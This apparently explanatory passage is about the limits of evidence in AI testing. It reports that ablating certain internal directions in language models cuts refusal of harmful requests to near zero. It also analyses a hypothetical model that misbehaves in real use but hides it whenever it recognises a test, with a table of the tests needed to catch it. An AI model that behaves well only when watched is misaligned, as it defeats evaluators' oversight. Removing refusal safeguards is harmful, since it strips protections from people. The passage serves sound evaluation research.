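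He and colleagues likewise test claims that don't require identifying one true mechanism. To establish that some set of at most three attention heads is enough for a task, they need to find only one such set, even if others exist. They registered 223 claims of this kind about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, then tested them on new prompts and confirmed 220. In five models, they also found internal directions whose removal cut refusal rates for harmful requests from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. This establishes that refusal depends on those directions for requests like the ones tested, but not that it does for every other kind of request.

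### Tests on which the candidates agree

He and colleagues measure the limit of any such experiment with a number, $D^*$. If the experimenter makes the best use of the available tests, $D^*$ is the average information per trial that separates the actual system from the most similar system for which the claim is false. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test with error probability $\alpha$ that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. For the regulator, $D^*$ is zero without the probing signal. With the signal and just two candidate models, $D^* = \sigma^2/8$, and setting $\alpha = 0.05$ gives the same $24/\sigma^2$ steps as before.

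Recognition of tests, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as increasingly common, can bring $D^*$ close to zero without any shortage of test questions. Consider a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test:

| Share of tests the model mistakes for real use | Misbehaviour per test | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
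|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 29 |
| 10% | 1% | 299 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

An evaluator who ran 300 tests without incident would have strong evidence against the first model in the table but very little against the third, although both misbehave equally often in real use. Making the tests more realistic moves the model up the table, but the evaluator still needs to know how often the model recognises them as tests. Asking the model may not help, since it could answer differently in a test than in real use.

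Researchers could also look for evidence inside the model. If they found the signal that marks a situation as a test, they could remove it, much as He and colleagues removed the direction behind refusals, and see whether the behaviour changed. A change would show that the good behaviour depended on the signal. No change would be harder to interpret, because the model might have a second signal that the researchers had left in place. In many of the chains of facts that Yavuz tested, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change a model's answer.
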